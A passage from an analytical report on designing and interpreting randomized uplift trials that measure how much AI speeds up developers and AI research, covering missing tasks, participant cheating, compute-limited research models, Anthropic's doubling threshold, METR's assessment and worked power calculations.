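Researchers can also assume a range for the speedups on missing tasks and report the resulting range for the average. If a quarter of the tasks are missing and their speedups are between 1x and 10x, an estimate of 1.79x becomes a range from 1.55x to 2.75x. The upper end is 10^0.25 = 1.78 times the lower end, however many tasks the trial includes. To keep this ratio below 1.33, the ratio of 2x to 1.5x, no more than about 12% of tasks can be missing, even before allowing for chance error.

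If a fifth of the tasks were missing for METR's new recruits, the interval from 0.92x to 1.18x would widen to a range from 0.93x to 1.8x, which includes 1.5x. With the speedups assumed here, the upper end reaches 1.5x once 11% of tasks are missing.

Researchers can reduce this uncertainty by asking participants to log every task they hold back and forecast how long it would take with and without AI. The log at least measures w. The forecasts are a weaker guide to the missing speedups, because developers in the first trial expected AI to save them time when it actually slowed them down.

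A better option is to time a random sample of the withheld tasks, perhaps 20, by offering participants enough extra pay that they agree to random assignment. If withheld tasks make up a quarter of the total, an error in their average shifts the overall average by only a quarter as much, so a small sample is enough. With 246 submitted tasks, 20 withheld ones and a σ of 0.62, the detectable ratio would be about 1.29x, compared with 1.25x if nobody withheld anything. But this only works if participants accept the offer for nearly all of the chosen tasks.

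### Tasks abandoned after the coin flip

Unlike withheld tasks, the AI-forbidden tasks that developers left undone are in the records, so researchers can count them and already have their forecasts.

How much abandoned tasks bias the estimated speedup depends on why people abandon them. If people skip AI-forbidden tasks because AI would have helped a lot, and their forecasts of how long tasks take without AI are accurate, the estimate hardly changes. The remaining AI-forbidden tasks still show how actual times compare with forecasts, and the AI-allowed group still contains the full range of tasks. But if people give up when a task drags on, the slowest AI-forbidden times are missing from the data. With σ at 0.62, losing the tenth of AI-forbidden tasks that are slowest relative to their forecasts makes a true 1.5x speedup look like 1.33x.

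Analysts can bound this error too. If participants finish every AI-allowed task but only 90% of AI-forbidden ones, the analysts drop a tenth of the AI-allowed tasks to match. They do this once with the slowest tenth and once with the fastest. In the example, dropping the slowest tenth gives a speedup of 1.5x, and dropping the fastest gives 1.18x. The 1.5x result is correct because participants had abandoned their slowest tasks. In a real trial, the analysts would usually have to report the whole range, however many tasks they had.

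### Agents running in parallel

Working on several tasks at once can hide a speedup. Suppose a developer starts AI agents on two tasks, divides their attention between the tasks, and finishes both after an hour. Each task would have taken an hour without AI, so the true speedup is 2x. If the developer reports an hour for each task, the records show no speedup.

If people do 30% of their AI-allowed tasks in pairs and report the full elapsed time for each task, a true 2x speedup is measured as 1.62x. This double counting always lowers the measured speedup, so a larger sample doesn't average it out. Researchers could forbid parallel work, but the trial would then leave out one of the main ways agents might save time.

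Recording total hours for a batch of tasks avoids the double counting. Participants could prepare several similar batches, flip a coin for each to decide whether AI is allowed, and record only when they start and stop work. A batch of five tasks then gives one measured time instead of five. This loses little precision if task times vary independently, but the trial needs more tasks if those in the same batch tend to run long or short together.

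### AI use on AI-forbidden tasks

Participants can also break the rules. Becker and colleagues checked screen recordings from the early-2025 trial and found AI use in about 6% of those where AI was forbidden. Search engines, which the rules allowed, sometimes use AI too. An expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected cheating to be a much bigger problem in uplift trials than in drug trials, where the comparison group usually can't get the drug.

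If people use AI on a share v of AI-forbidden tasks, and those tasks are typical, the measured speedup is the true speedup raised to the power 1 − v.

| True speedup | Measured if v is 6% | Measured if v is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 1.46x | 1.38x |
| 2x | 1.92x | 1.74x |
| 3x | 2.81x | 2.41x |

At the 6% rate, cheating matters little for most decisions. At 20%, a true 3x speedup would look closer to 2x than to 3x. A larger trial can make up for the lost power, but it can't correct the estimate. With 20% cheating, detecting a 1.5x speedup against 1x takes 116 tasks instead of 74, and the estimate is still centred on 1.38x.

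The tasks people cheat on are probably not typical, though. In the example with equal numbers of 1.2x and 4x tasks, cheating on a random 20% of AI-forbidden tasks reduces the measured speedup from 2.19x to 1.87x. If that 20% consists only of 4x tasks, the measured speedup falls to 1.66x.

Removing AI-forbidden tasks on which people used AI anyway can bring back selection bias. Someone who has been stuck on a bug for three hours has more reason to cheat than someone who is nearly finished, so this removes slow AI-forbidden tasks, just as abandonment does. It is safer to keep each task in the group chosen by the coin flip, measure how often people cheat, and correct the average for it.

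Practitioners told Paskov and colleagues about several ways to reduce or measure cheating. Researchers can monitor AI use, block AI websites, or hand out restricted laptops. They can also offer an "amnesty" after the study, when participants can admit to cheating without penalty. An amnesty would be especially useful for estimating v, because participants would have less reason to lie. Several practitioners also stressed giving participants an incentive to follow the rules, rather than only trying to catch those who break them.

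### The effect of access and the effect of use

METR's trials measure the effect of access to AI, so a developer who chooses not to use AI on an AI-allowed task is following the protocol. Those tasks count toward the estimate.

The effect of use is the speedup on tasks where permission changes whether someone uses AI. As in the Copilot trials, researchers can estimate it by dividing the effect of access, here on the log scale, by the difference in AI use between the two groups. In METR's first trial, developers used AI on about 83% of recorded tasks where it was allowed and 6% where it was not, a difference of 77 percentage points. The 19% slowdown from access therefore corresponds to a slowdown of about 25% from use. This calculation assumes that permission affects task times only through AI use, and that the recorded tasks are typical of all tasks.

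The two effects can lie on opposite sides of a threshold. If people use AI on only half of the tasks where it is allowed and never use it where it is forbidden, a 2x speedup from use becomes a 1.41x speedup from access. A company that then persuaded everyone to use AI on every allowed task could cross a 1.5x threshold without any improvement in the AI, provided it helped just as much on the remaining tasks.

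### Effort and quality

Most of the errors so far make the speedup look too small, but knowing that AI is forbidden could have the opposite effect. Paskov and colleagues point out that participants usually know whether they are using AI, so their expectations can affect the result. One developer in METR's late-2025 trial compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber. If people who feel this way take 10% longer than they need to on AI-forbidden tasks, a true 1.5x speedup would be measured as 1.65x. METR has good reasons to call its estimate a likely lower bound, but because of this possible bias, the trial can't guarantee that it is one.

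Some of METR's developers also said that the quality of their code, or the amount of testing and documentation, depended on whether they could use AI, so tasks that took the same time may not have involved the same work. Others chose different kinds of tasks to suit AI agents. METR later separated the speedup on old tasks, the speedup on new tasks and the increase in value, because these three measures can differ widely when people change what they work on.

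### What other designs would fix

METR's February update lists several ways to replace or repair the design. The power figures below are based on a σ of 0.62 and a person-level spread of 0.3, except in the row on pay.

| Design | What it improves | What remains | Cost in power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, intensive trial | Compliance, and perhaps refusals | Long projects are missing | Detectable ratio of 1.39x with 16 people for 20 hours each |
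| Higher pay | Refusals and withheld tasks | Some people refuse at any price | A third of the tasks if pay triples on a fixed budget |
| Assigned tasks | Withheld tasks | Refusals, and tasks unlike real work | Detectable ratio of 1.63x with 30 people sharing 15 tasks |
| Randomizing whole developers | Some of the withholding | More refusals and dropouts | 28 to 54 people instead of 16 |

A short trial loses little power. If the speedup is 1.5x, a participant can finish about 12 two-hour tasks in 20 hours, so 16 people complete about 190. People may also agree to a week without AI when they would refuse several months. But Paskov and colleagues note that while short, tightly controlled studies make it easier to identify the effect of AI, they may not reflect how people really use AI.

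Higher pay means fewer tasks for the same money. With σ at 0.7, roughly the value for METR's new recruits, 800 tasks give a standard error of 0.049. Tripling the pay leaves about 267 tasks and a standard error of 0.086. The higher pay is still worthwhile if it removes a bias of more than about 7%, and withheld tasks could easily cause one that large. METR instead cut pay to a third and collected over three times as many tasks. If the tasks took about as long as before, total wages were similar, and the extra precision probably did not make up for the added selection bias.

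Assigning fewer tasks to be done without AI is a cheaper way to make developers more willing to submit tasks, although METR doesn't list it. If only one task in ten is randomly assigned to be done without AI, submitting the 20-hour task adds an average of 1.8 hours to the developer's work, instead of 9 with an even split. Detecting a 1.5x speedup then takes about 204 tasks instead of 74, but developers do only about 20 of them without AI, compared with 37 in an even split.

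Assigning tasks stops participants from choosing what to submit and allows every participant to get the same list. But *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) objects that studies with assigned tasks do not show whether developers get more done in their actual work. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of Microsoft's use of coding agents, says that letting developers bring their own work is more realistic but leads to smaller studies. Some of the practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues recommended a shared task library, which would spread the work of writing enough tasks across studies.

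Assigning tasks also doesn't restore people's old ability to work without AI, so lost skill can still inflate the measured speedup. The post *cyborg evals* argues that almost all software engineers now depend on language models. It gives a hypothetical example of a task that took 8 hours in 2024 and would take 20 today.

If a trial randomizes developers instead of tasks, people know in advance whether they may use AI, so they don't risk losing it on each new task. METR warns that this design worsens selection effects among developers, because those assigned to the group without AI have to give it up for everything. If the keenest AI users then drop out of that group, the two groups are no longer comparable.

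Randomizing developers instead of tasks reduces power by an amount that depends on how well forecasts account for differences between people. With 15 tasks per person, a trial that randomizes tasks needs 16 people to detect a ratio of 1.36x. If people's average log times still differ with a standard deviation of 0.3 after adjusting for forecasts, a trial that randomizes developers requires 54 people to detect the same ratio. With a standard deviation of 0.1, it requires 28. In METR's first trial, little difference between developers remained after adjusting for forecasts, so 28 may be closer for similar work.

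### Trials since February 2026

By July, METR researcher Kwa (2026) had written that developers' preference for using AI ruled out measuring their speedup with a randomized trial. METR's list of research notes through November includes only one new randomized uplift trial since the February update, and that trial avoids the problem by letting all participants use AI.

METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models, the newer Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same script for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8x.

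This design assigns the task and randomizes by person, and nobody has to give up AI. Counting only active human time also avoids double counting when agents run in the background. But 1.8x is the speedup from Fable 5 relative to Opus 4.6, so we can't tell from it whether the speedup over no AI has passed 1.5x or 2x. If Opus 4.6 gave a 1.5x speedup over no AI on this task, Fable 5 would give 2.7x. The pilot also used only one task, and the result might be very different on another.

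Researchers could link such comparisons by multiplying the speedups from one model to the next, but the errors accumulate. If each comparison has a standard error of 0.15, the smallest detectable speedup grows from 1.52x for one comparison to 1.81x for two and 2.07x for three. The chain also has to start with a comparison against no AI. METR's early-2025 trial could provide one, but only if the later comparisons involve similar people and tasks.

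A company could collect these comparisons whenever it introduces a new model. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues pointed out that companies often release products in phases anyway. A company could randomly choose which half of its researchers gets the new model first and compare the two halves for a few weeks. It would have to keep the old model available and stop the first group from sharing the new one, but nobody would have to work without AI.

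## From faster tasks to faster research

An uplift trial estimates the labour speedup, which is how much faster researchers do their own work with AI, but only for the kinds of task in the trial. A policy threshold may concern the research speedup, which is how much faster AI research as a whole advances because of AI. The research speedup is usually smaller because researchers also do work that AI helps with less, and because they need computing power to test their ideas, which faster coding doesn't provide.

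### The share of research time

Suppose a trial of coding tasks finds a speedup of 3x, and researchers without AI spend half of a 40-hour week coding. If AI doesn't help with anything else, the same week's work takes 20/3 + 20 = 26.7 hours, so the labour speedup is 1.5x. Even if AI wrote all the code instantly, the labour speedup would be only 2x.

This calculation assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work. When code becomes cheap, they may write more of it, for example to run an extra check that they would otherwise have skipped. In a July note on Anthropic, Kwa uses a standard economic formula that allows for this:

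labour speedup = (q × g^(s − 1) + 1 − q)^(1/(s − 1))

Here q is coding's share of working time without AI, g is the coding speedup, and s measures how easily extra code can replace other work. If s is 0, the mix of coding and other work is fixed, as in the example. As s approaches 1, the formula approaches g^q. The table uses q = 50%.

| How easily code replaces other work (s) | Labour speedup if coding is 3x as fast | Labour speedup if coding is 8x as fast |
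|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5x | 1.8x |
| 0.5 | 1.6x | 2.2x |
| 1 | 1.7x | 2.8x |
| 2 | 2.0x | 4.5x |

The value of s matters about as much as the chance error of a small trial when the coding speedup is 3x, and much more when it is 8x. The share of time spent on coding, q, is also uncertain. With s at 1 and coding 3x as fast, the labour speedup is 1.4x if q is 30% and 2.2x if q is 70%. Kwa chose 50% because it was roughly the median of what people considered reasonable when asked. A company can get a better estimate by recording how its researchers spend their time, as Chan and colleagues propose.

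Kwa prefers to start from the amount of code instead of the coding speedup. Anthropic had reported that its contributors were merging 8 times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. With q at 50%, this implies a labour speedup between 2.75x and 2.91x for any s from 0.5 to 2. The range is narrow because the amount of code already reflects how researchers have shifted their time. But lines of code are a poor measure if AI writes longer code for the same job. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers added somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, and AI helps less with the most important code, Kwa's estimate falls to between 1.84x and 2.08x. Timing tasks in a trial avoids the problem of longer code but doesn't show how people reallocate their time, so it helps to have both kinds of data.

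A trial may also include tasks that people do only because AI makes them quick. Suppose a researcher with AI spends 30 hours on experiments that would take 45 hours without it, and 10 hours on data dashboards that would take 100. The same week's tasks would take 145 hours without AI, so AI makes them 3.6x as fast. But nobody would have spent 100 hours on the dashboards. If they are worth only as much as 10 hours of experimental work without AI, the researcher produced the value of 55 such hours in 40, a gain of 1.4x. A trial that samples from this researcher's current task list could greatly overstate how much AI adds to their research.

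### Dependence on computing power

AI researchers test their ideas by running experiments on a limited supply of chips. If they have twice as many ideas but can't run more experiments, research speeds up by less than 2x. Ryan Greenblatt's model of this, from Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, is

speed of research = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Labour is how fast researchers work compared with working without AI, and compute is the computing power available for experiments. Because the exponents add up to 1, doubling both inputs doubles the speed of research. With compute fixed, a research speedup of R requires a labour speedup of R^(1/0.55).

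Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents and considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible for labour.

| Exponent for labour | Labour speedup for 1.5x research | For 2x research | For 3x research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.9x | 10.1x | 39x |
| 0.4 | 2.8x | 5.7x | 15.6x |
| 0.55 | 2.1x | 3.5x | 7.4x |
| 0.7 | 1.8x | 2.7x | 4.8x |

A trial that finds a labour speedup of 2x is therefore weak evidence that research has sped up by even 1.5x. If the 2x applies only to coding, and coding is half the work, the research speedup would be about 1.2x.

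Uncertainty about the exponent can exceed the trial's sampling error. Suppose a trial as precise as METR's early-2025 one finds a labour speedup of 3.5x, with a 95% interval from 3.0x to 4.1x. With an exponent of 0.55, this converts to a research speedup of 2.0x, with an interval from 1.8x to 2.2x. But if the exponent could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.7, a labour speedup of 3.5x could convert to a research speedup anywhere from 1.65x to 2.40x. If we treat that span as a 95% range and add the sampling error, the combined interval runs from 1.62x to 2.45x. Even an unlimited number of tasks would only narrow it to 1.65x to 2.40x.

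If planners knew the exponent, a threshold for research speedup would need a smaller trial than one for labour speedup. Research speedups of 1.5x and 2x correspond to labour speedups of 2.1x and 3.5x, which are further apart. With σ at 0.62 and the usual error rates, telling them apart takes 46 tasks, compared with 146 for labour speedups of 1.5x and 2x. Beyond 46 tasks, money would be better spent studying how research depends on compute than timing more tasks.

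An ordinary uplift trial provides little information about the exponent. METR's early-2025 trial counted only active work, so its results would have excluded time spent waiting for an experiment. A few participants can also run extra experiments without noticeably slowing their colleagues, but a whole company of faster researchers would compete for the same chips.

The conversion also changes if the company adds compute. Doubling the speed of research takes a 3.5x labour speedup with fixed compute, but only 2x if compute also doubles. More compute can also speed up research without any help from AI. Kwa estimates that compute grows about threefold a year, which on its own makes research about 1.6x faster in Greenblatt's model.

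### Anthropic's threshold

The doubling threshold in Anthropic's policy applies to a broader quantity than either the labour speedup or the research speedup. As Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the July version, it has two conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
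- This is plausibly due to AI automating the research, and not to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

In April, in the system card for its Mythos Preview model, Anthropic had described the same idea as a "sustained, AI-attributable doubling of the overall pace of our AI progress". That description excludes a brief jump after one model release and a doubling caused by buying more chips. The word "expects" allows the company to declare the threshold met before any data show a doubling.

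Overall progress also comes from training models with more compute, which faster researchers don't directly affect. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of progress to better algorithms and one third to larger training runs. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, doubling overall progress requires algorithms to improve 2.5x as fast:

2/3 × 2.5 + 1/3 = 2

This doubling requires a labour speedup of about 5.3x, or from 3.7x to 9.9x if the exponent for labour is between 0.7 and 0.4. Other estimates of the required speedup differ even more. Greenblatt reports that it is around 8x in a model by the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. Anthropic wrote that the doubling would require roughly ten times the uplift it had observed. Its staff had reported a 4x productivity gain, so this could mean 40x, which Greenblatt considers much too high.

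Cotra puts the labour speedup needed at 4x to 9x at the start of an acceleration, and perhaps 10x after several months. The requirement rises because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so each new improvement takes more work. A labour speedup that doubled progress in January might therefore not double it in December. Without an agreed conversion from labour speedup to research progress, a trial that finds a labour speedup of 6x could be used to argue either that Anthropic has crossed its threshold or that it is far below it.

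### METR's estimate of the pace of progress

Researchers can avoid the conversion by measuring how quickly new models improve. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) takes this approach. METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. The main public measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many benchmarks into one score.

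According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that the score had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5x to 2.8x. Progress on these benchmarks has therefore almost certainly sped up, but it is unclear whether it has doubled, because the interval includes 2x.

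Anthropic's own estimates were just as close to 2x. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's public risk report in August described the acceleration as "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just below 2x, and Anthropic considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97x from one of the indicators in that version. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", which seems right, since no data of this kind could distinguish 1.97x from 2x.

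Adding people to an uplift trial would not narrow METR's interval, because the estimate comes from how scores change from one model to the next. Its random error depends on the number of models, the time they cover and the quality of the benchmarks. The interval implies a standard error of about 0.16 on the log scale. Telling 1.9x from 2x with 80% power would take a standard error of about 0.018, which requires roughly 75 times as much independent data, far more than Anthropic's model releases can provide.

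More models would not resolve the choices in the analysis either.

| Analysis | Pace relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9x |
| 95% interval for the main estimate | 1.5x to 2.8x |
| Range across other reasonable analyses | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4x |

The lowest alternative estimate, 1.1x, is far below the bottom of the main interval. That interval covers only chance error within one analysis, much as a trial's interval leaves out the effect of missing tasks. The choice of models also changes the result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that including recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7x to 1.9x. METR suggests that the figure with all developers may be lower because earlier scores understated Anthropic's models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks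 less than its competitors do.

The comparison period is another source of uncertainty. If progress was unusually slow before October 2025, an ordinary pace afterwards would look like an acceleration. Anthropic's policy uses the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, which may be higher than METR's baseline. If it was 20% higher, for example, METR's 1.9x would be 1.6x under that policy.

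METR judged overall that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3x or 3x. METR also relied on evidence that readers can't check, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, and METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, read the public version and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. The benchmark estimate alone is too imprecise to justify that conclusion, although the redacted evidence might.

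### How much of the acceleration AI caused

Unlike a randomized trial, a trend in benchmark scores can't show that AI caused a speedup, because much else at the company changed over the same period. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it, but thought other factors had probably played a larger role in late 2025.

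If AI caused 80% of an acceleration to 1.9x, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7x. The total pace needed to meet the policy's second condition depends on how one reads it. If AI's contribution alone has to double progress, the total pace would need to be at least about 2.25x, assuming the same 80% share. If AI only has to be the main cause of a doubling, 2x is enough.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the 80% is too high. When AI makes researchers more productive, each chip used for experiments becomes more valuable, because researchers have more ideas to test. A company would then want to increase its research compute in proportion. Suppose AI multiplies labour by K and the company multiplies research compute by K as well. In Greenblatt's model, the research speedup is

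K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K

On the log scale, labour accounts for 55% of this and compute for 45%. If METR's 80% is split the same way, AI accounts for 44% of the acceleration, research compute for 36%, and other causes for the remaining 20%. AI's direct contribution would then raise the pace to only about 1.3x or 1.4x. METR's finding about training compute doesn't resolve this objection, because a company can run more experiments without speeding up the growth of its final training runs.

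Tadepalli infers the extra compute from the company's incentives. Some interviews fit this account. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), one Anthropic researcher told METR that code was no longer a bottleneck, and that only ideas and compute were. But Tadepalli assumes the company can keep buying compute at about the same price. If it had to take chips from training or from paying customers, it would probably add less compute. Tadepalli acknowledges this weakness, but calculates that the cost of extra compute would have to rise about 2.5-fold with each doubling for AI's share to reach 80%.

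The conclusion that AI's share is below half also depends on the exponent for labour. Raising it from 0.55 to 0.7 in the same calculation raises AI's share to 56%. Tadepalli considers a much higher exponent unlikely because AI companies spend more on research compute than on staff, and companies should spend more on the inputs that contribute more.

METR and Tadepalli may partly be answering different questions. If Anthropic bought extra compute only because AI had made it worth buying, the acceleration from that compute would not have happened without AI. It is then reasonable to count it as an effect of AI, and 80% could be correct. But someone who wants to know how much faster research would be if AI improved and compute stayed fixed should leave it out. The threshold's second condition seems closer to this question, because it excludes faster growth in compute. It would help if Anthropic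 specified how it treats compute that it buys in response to AI.

Data on how much compute goes to experiments could settle part of the dispute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the company publish how it allocates compute, how much of its research AI performs, and how well people oversee AI agents. If the published categories separate experiments from final training runs, a history of these figures would show whether compute for experiments grew in proportion to AI's help.

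### What staff surveys add

Surveys can cover everyone at a company and all their work, including the long projects and management that trials leave out. They also don't require anyone to give up AI, but respondents have to imagine how their work would have gone without it.

In METR's survey from February to April 2026, 349 technical workers reported a median speed gain of 3x. When METR asked about the value of their work in three ways, the medians were only 1.4x to 2x. If these were labour speedups at an AI company with fixed compute, Greenblatt's model would give research speedups of about 1.8x for the speed question and 1.2x to 1.5x for the value questions. The wording of a survey question could therefore determine whether the research speedup appears to exceed 1.5x.

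METR considers value more relevant to the pace of AI research. But value is harder to judge, and METR found signs that the highest estimates were too high. Seven people gave at least two value estimates of 10x or more. METR could see public results from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

A larger survey would not remove these errors. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may have been unusually interested in AI. METR's staff reported lower gains than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial in which developers had misjudged their speed.

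The developers in that trial estimated their speedup at 1.25x, about 1.5 times the measured 0.84x, which gives a rough idea of how large a correction might be. Dividing the survey's 3x by 1.5 gives 2x. But with chance error in the trial alone, the correction could be anywhere from 1.3 to 1.7, which gives a range of 1.7x to 2.4x. The developers were also using much weaker AI. People who have used AI agents every day for a year may judge their speed better, or worse if they no longer remember how long the work used to take.

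Companies can estimate a more relevant correction by surveying the participants in their own trial. Suppose the participants report a labour speedup of 3x and the trial measures 2x on the same tasks, so they overstate the speedup by a factor of 1.5. If the whole company reports 3.6x on comparable work, dividing by 1.5 gives 2.4x. This extends the trial's result to people who did not take part, but the corrected figure can't be more precise than the trial. The correction also assumes that people outside the trial exaggerate by the same factor, and the company would have to repeat the comparison as its models change.

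Anthropic's earlier surveys were too vague for this. After its staff reported a 4x productivity gain, Greenblatt objected that the company had not explained what the question meant. He guessed that the labour speedup was about 1.55x. In his model, a 4x labour speedup would make overall progress about 1.75x as fast, while a 1.55x speedup would make it only about 1.2x as fast, so the two figures imply very different levels of risk. By November, according to Cotra, staff were informally reporting a gain of about 12x from internal models.

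Sample sizes have also been small. METR notes that the surveys in the system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had fewer than 20 respondents, and that the 4x figure came from a Slack poll of 130 people. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR criticised the narrow range of answer options and found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no".

METR recommends asking managers or people who study productivity, since they may judge the value of work more accurately than the people doing it. Greenblatt would rather hear from employees who have thought carefully about the different meanings of uplift than from a representative sample. Both approaches accept some selection bias in return for better answers. METR also wants to survey the same people repeatedly and compare their predictions with their later reports. This would reveal inconsistent answers, but people could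 be consistently wrong, so it doesn't replace calibration against measured times.

### Combining trials, trends and surveys

Chan and colleagues argue that no single measure tracks the automation of AI research perfectly, but that different measures can compensate for each other's weaknesses. For a speedup threshold, this works best if each part of the calculation comes from a source that measures it well.

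Suppose a trial finds that AI makes coding 3x as fast, and time records show that coding takes up half of the working time without AI. A calibrated survey suggests that the other half of the work is 1.3x as fast. If s is 1, the calculation is:

- The labour speedup is 3^0.5 × 1.3^0.5 = 1.97x.
- With fixed compute, the research speedup is 1.97^0.55 = 1.45x.
- With two thirds of progress coming from algorithms, overall progress is 2/3 × 1.45 + 1/3 = 1.30x as fast.

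Suppose the company's benchmark scores are nevertheless rising 1.9x as fast as before. The 1.3x figure is a prediction of AI's effect with compute fixed, while the 1.9x figure includes every cause, so averaging them would make little sense. In this model, extra experiments would explain the whole gap if research compute were about 2.9 times what it would have been at the old rate of growth. The company can check this against its records. If compute growth hardly changed, some other assumption is wrong: the trial may have missed the tasks where AI helps most, the exponent for labour may be higher than 0.55, or the benchmark scores may be rising faster than real ability.

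Reporting the calculation for several exponents and time shares also shows which unknown matters most. In this example, changing the exponent from 0.4 to 0.7 raises the predicted pace of overall progress from 1.2x to 1.4x, still well below 2x. The company would learn more from investigating the gap than from refining the exponent. If the prediction were 1.9x, a change in the exponent could easily move it across the 2x threshold.

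Agreement between sources counts as extra evidence only if they are reasonably independent. METR's assessment already drew on employee surveys and interviews as well as benchmark scores, so a new survey of the same employees would partly repeat it. Cotra finds the 12x reported by Anthropic's staff surprisingly close to the estimated 10x needed to explain the acceleration. But the 10x is very uncertain, and nobody has calibrated the 12x against measured task times. If staff overestimated by the same factor of 1.5 as METR's early-2025 developers, the true figure would be 8x, which would still fit the 4x to 9x range for the start of an acceleration.

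## Two complete trial plans, for 1.5x against 1x and 3x against 2x

If AI speeds up every task by the same factor, the simple formula gives 74 tasks for telling 1.5x from 1x and the same number for telling 3x from 2x. In the two plans below, speedups vary between people and between tasks, and they vary more when AI helps more. With this variation, telling 1.5x from 1x takes 14 people and 168 tasks, and telling 3x from 2x takes 26 people and 312 tasks.

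### The assumptions

Both plans follow METR's design of self-chosen tasks with forecasts, but allow AI on exactly half of each person's tasks.

| Assumption | 1.5x against 1x | 3x against 2x | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speedup under the null hypothesis | 1x | 2x | The claim to test |
| True typical speedup | 1.5x | 3x | The claim to test |
| Two-sided α | 5% | 5% | Convention |
| Power | 80% | 80% | Convention |
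| σ for AI-forbidden tasks | 0.62 | 0.62 | METR's early-2025 trial |
| Person-level spread | 0.3 | 0.5 | Judgement, with weak evidence for the first value |
| Task-level spread | 0.4 | 0.8 | Judgement |
| Average task length without AI | 2 hours | 2 hours | METR's early-2025 trial |
| Pay | $150 an hour | $150 an hour | METR's early-2025 trial |

The value of σ has the best support. The first person-level spread is a little above the 0.2 that METR's late-2025 data suggest. The task-level spreads are closer to guesses. A spread of 0.4 around 1.5x means a typical person gets a speedup between 1.0x and 2.2x on about two thirds of tasks. With a spread of 0.8 around 3x, the range is 1.3x to 6.7x.

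The spreads plausibly grow with the effect. An AI that triples people's speed on average might do some tasks almost alone and barely help with others. But METR's data can't confirm this, because neither of its trials found an average speedup near 3x.

Both plans also leave out differences between companies, which could be large. According to *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, if effects vary between settings as much as they do in medicine, the AI tools in METR's early-2025 trial could have given a speedup of anything from 0.3x to 2.4x in another setting.

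### The plan for 1.5x against 1x

The variance of the estimate, which is the square of its standard error, has one part from tasks and one from people:

variance = 2 × (σ² for AI-forbidden tasks + σ² for AI-allowed tasks)/tasks + (person-level spread)²/people

For AI-forbidden tasks, σ² is 0.62² = 0.384. For AI-allowed tasks, the task-level spread adds 0.4² = 0.16, which makes 0.544. With 12 people doing 12 tasks each, the trial has 144 tasks, so

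variance = 2 × (0.384 + 0.544)/144 + 0.3²/12 = 0.0129 + 0.0075 = 0.0204

The standard error is the square root of this variance, 0.143. The detectable ratio is e^(2.8 × 0.143) = 1.49, just below the required 1.5, so by this formula 12 people doing 12 tasks each are enough.

### The plan for 3x against 2x

Here the task-level spread adds 0.8² = 0.64 to the variance of AI-allowed tasks, which makes 1.024. With 24 people and 270 tasks,

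variance = 2 × (0.384 + 1.024)/270 + 0.5²/24 = 0.0104 + 0.0104 = 0.0208

The standard error is 0.144 and the detectable ratio is again just below 1.5. The trial needs twice as many people and nearly twice as many tasks as the first plan, although the ratio to detect is the same. If speedups varied no more around 3x than around 1.5x, the first plan would work for both claims.

With only 12 people, the person-level part of the variance is 0.0208, and the total variance must be no more than 0.0209. Meeting that limit would take about 25,000 tasks, or about 2,000 per person.

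The spreads might also grow faster than this plan assumes. If they grew in proportion to the logarithm of the speedup, they would reach 0.81 and 1.08 at 3x, and the trial would need about 49 people with 12 tasks each.

The typical speedup of 3x is a geometric mean. If speedups are unrelated to how long tasks take without AI, the speedup in total time under this plan is 1.9x. A trial could therefore correctly conclude that the typical speedup exceeds 2x while total hours fall by less than half. If the policy's threshold refers to total hours, the researchers need to plan the trial around the speedup in total time.

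### The correction for small numbers of people

The formula treats the person-level spread as known, but researchers have to estimate it from the participants. In the simplest analysis, they subtract each person's average log time with AI from their average without it, after adjusting for the forecasts. This gives one estimated speedup per person, and they run a t-test on those estimates. They therefore estimate the spread from only 12 numbers, however many tasks the 12 people do.

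With 12 numbers, the cutoff for a significant result rises from 1.96 standard errors to 2.20, and the power of the first plan falls from 81% to about 73%. The second plan falls from 80% to about 77%. Adding two people to each restores the power:

| | 1.5x against 1x | 3x against 2x |
|---|---|---|
| People | 14 | 26 |
| Tasks per person | 12 | 12 |
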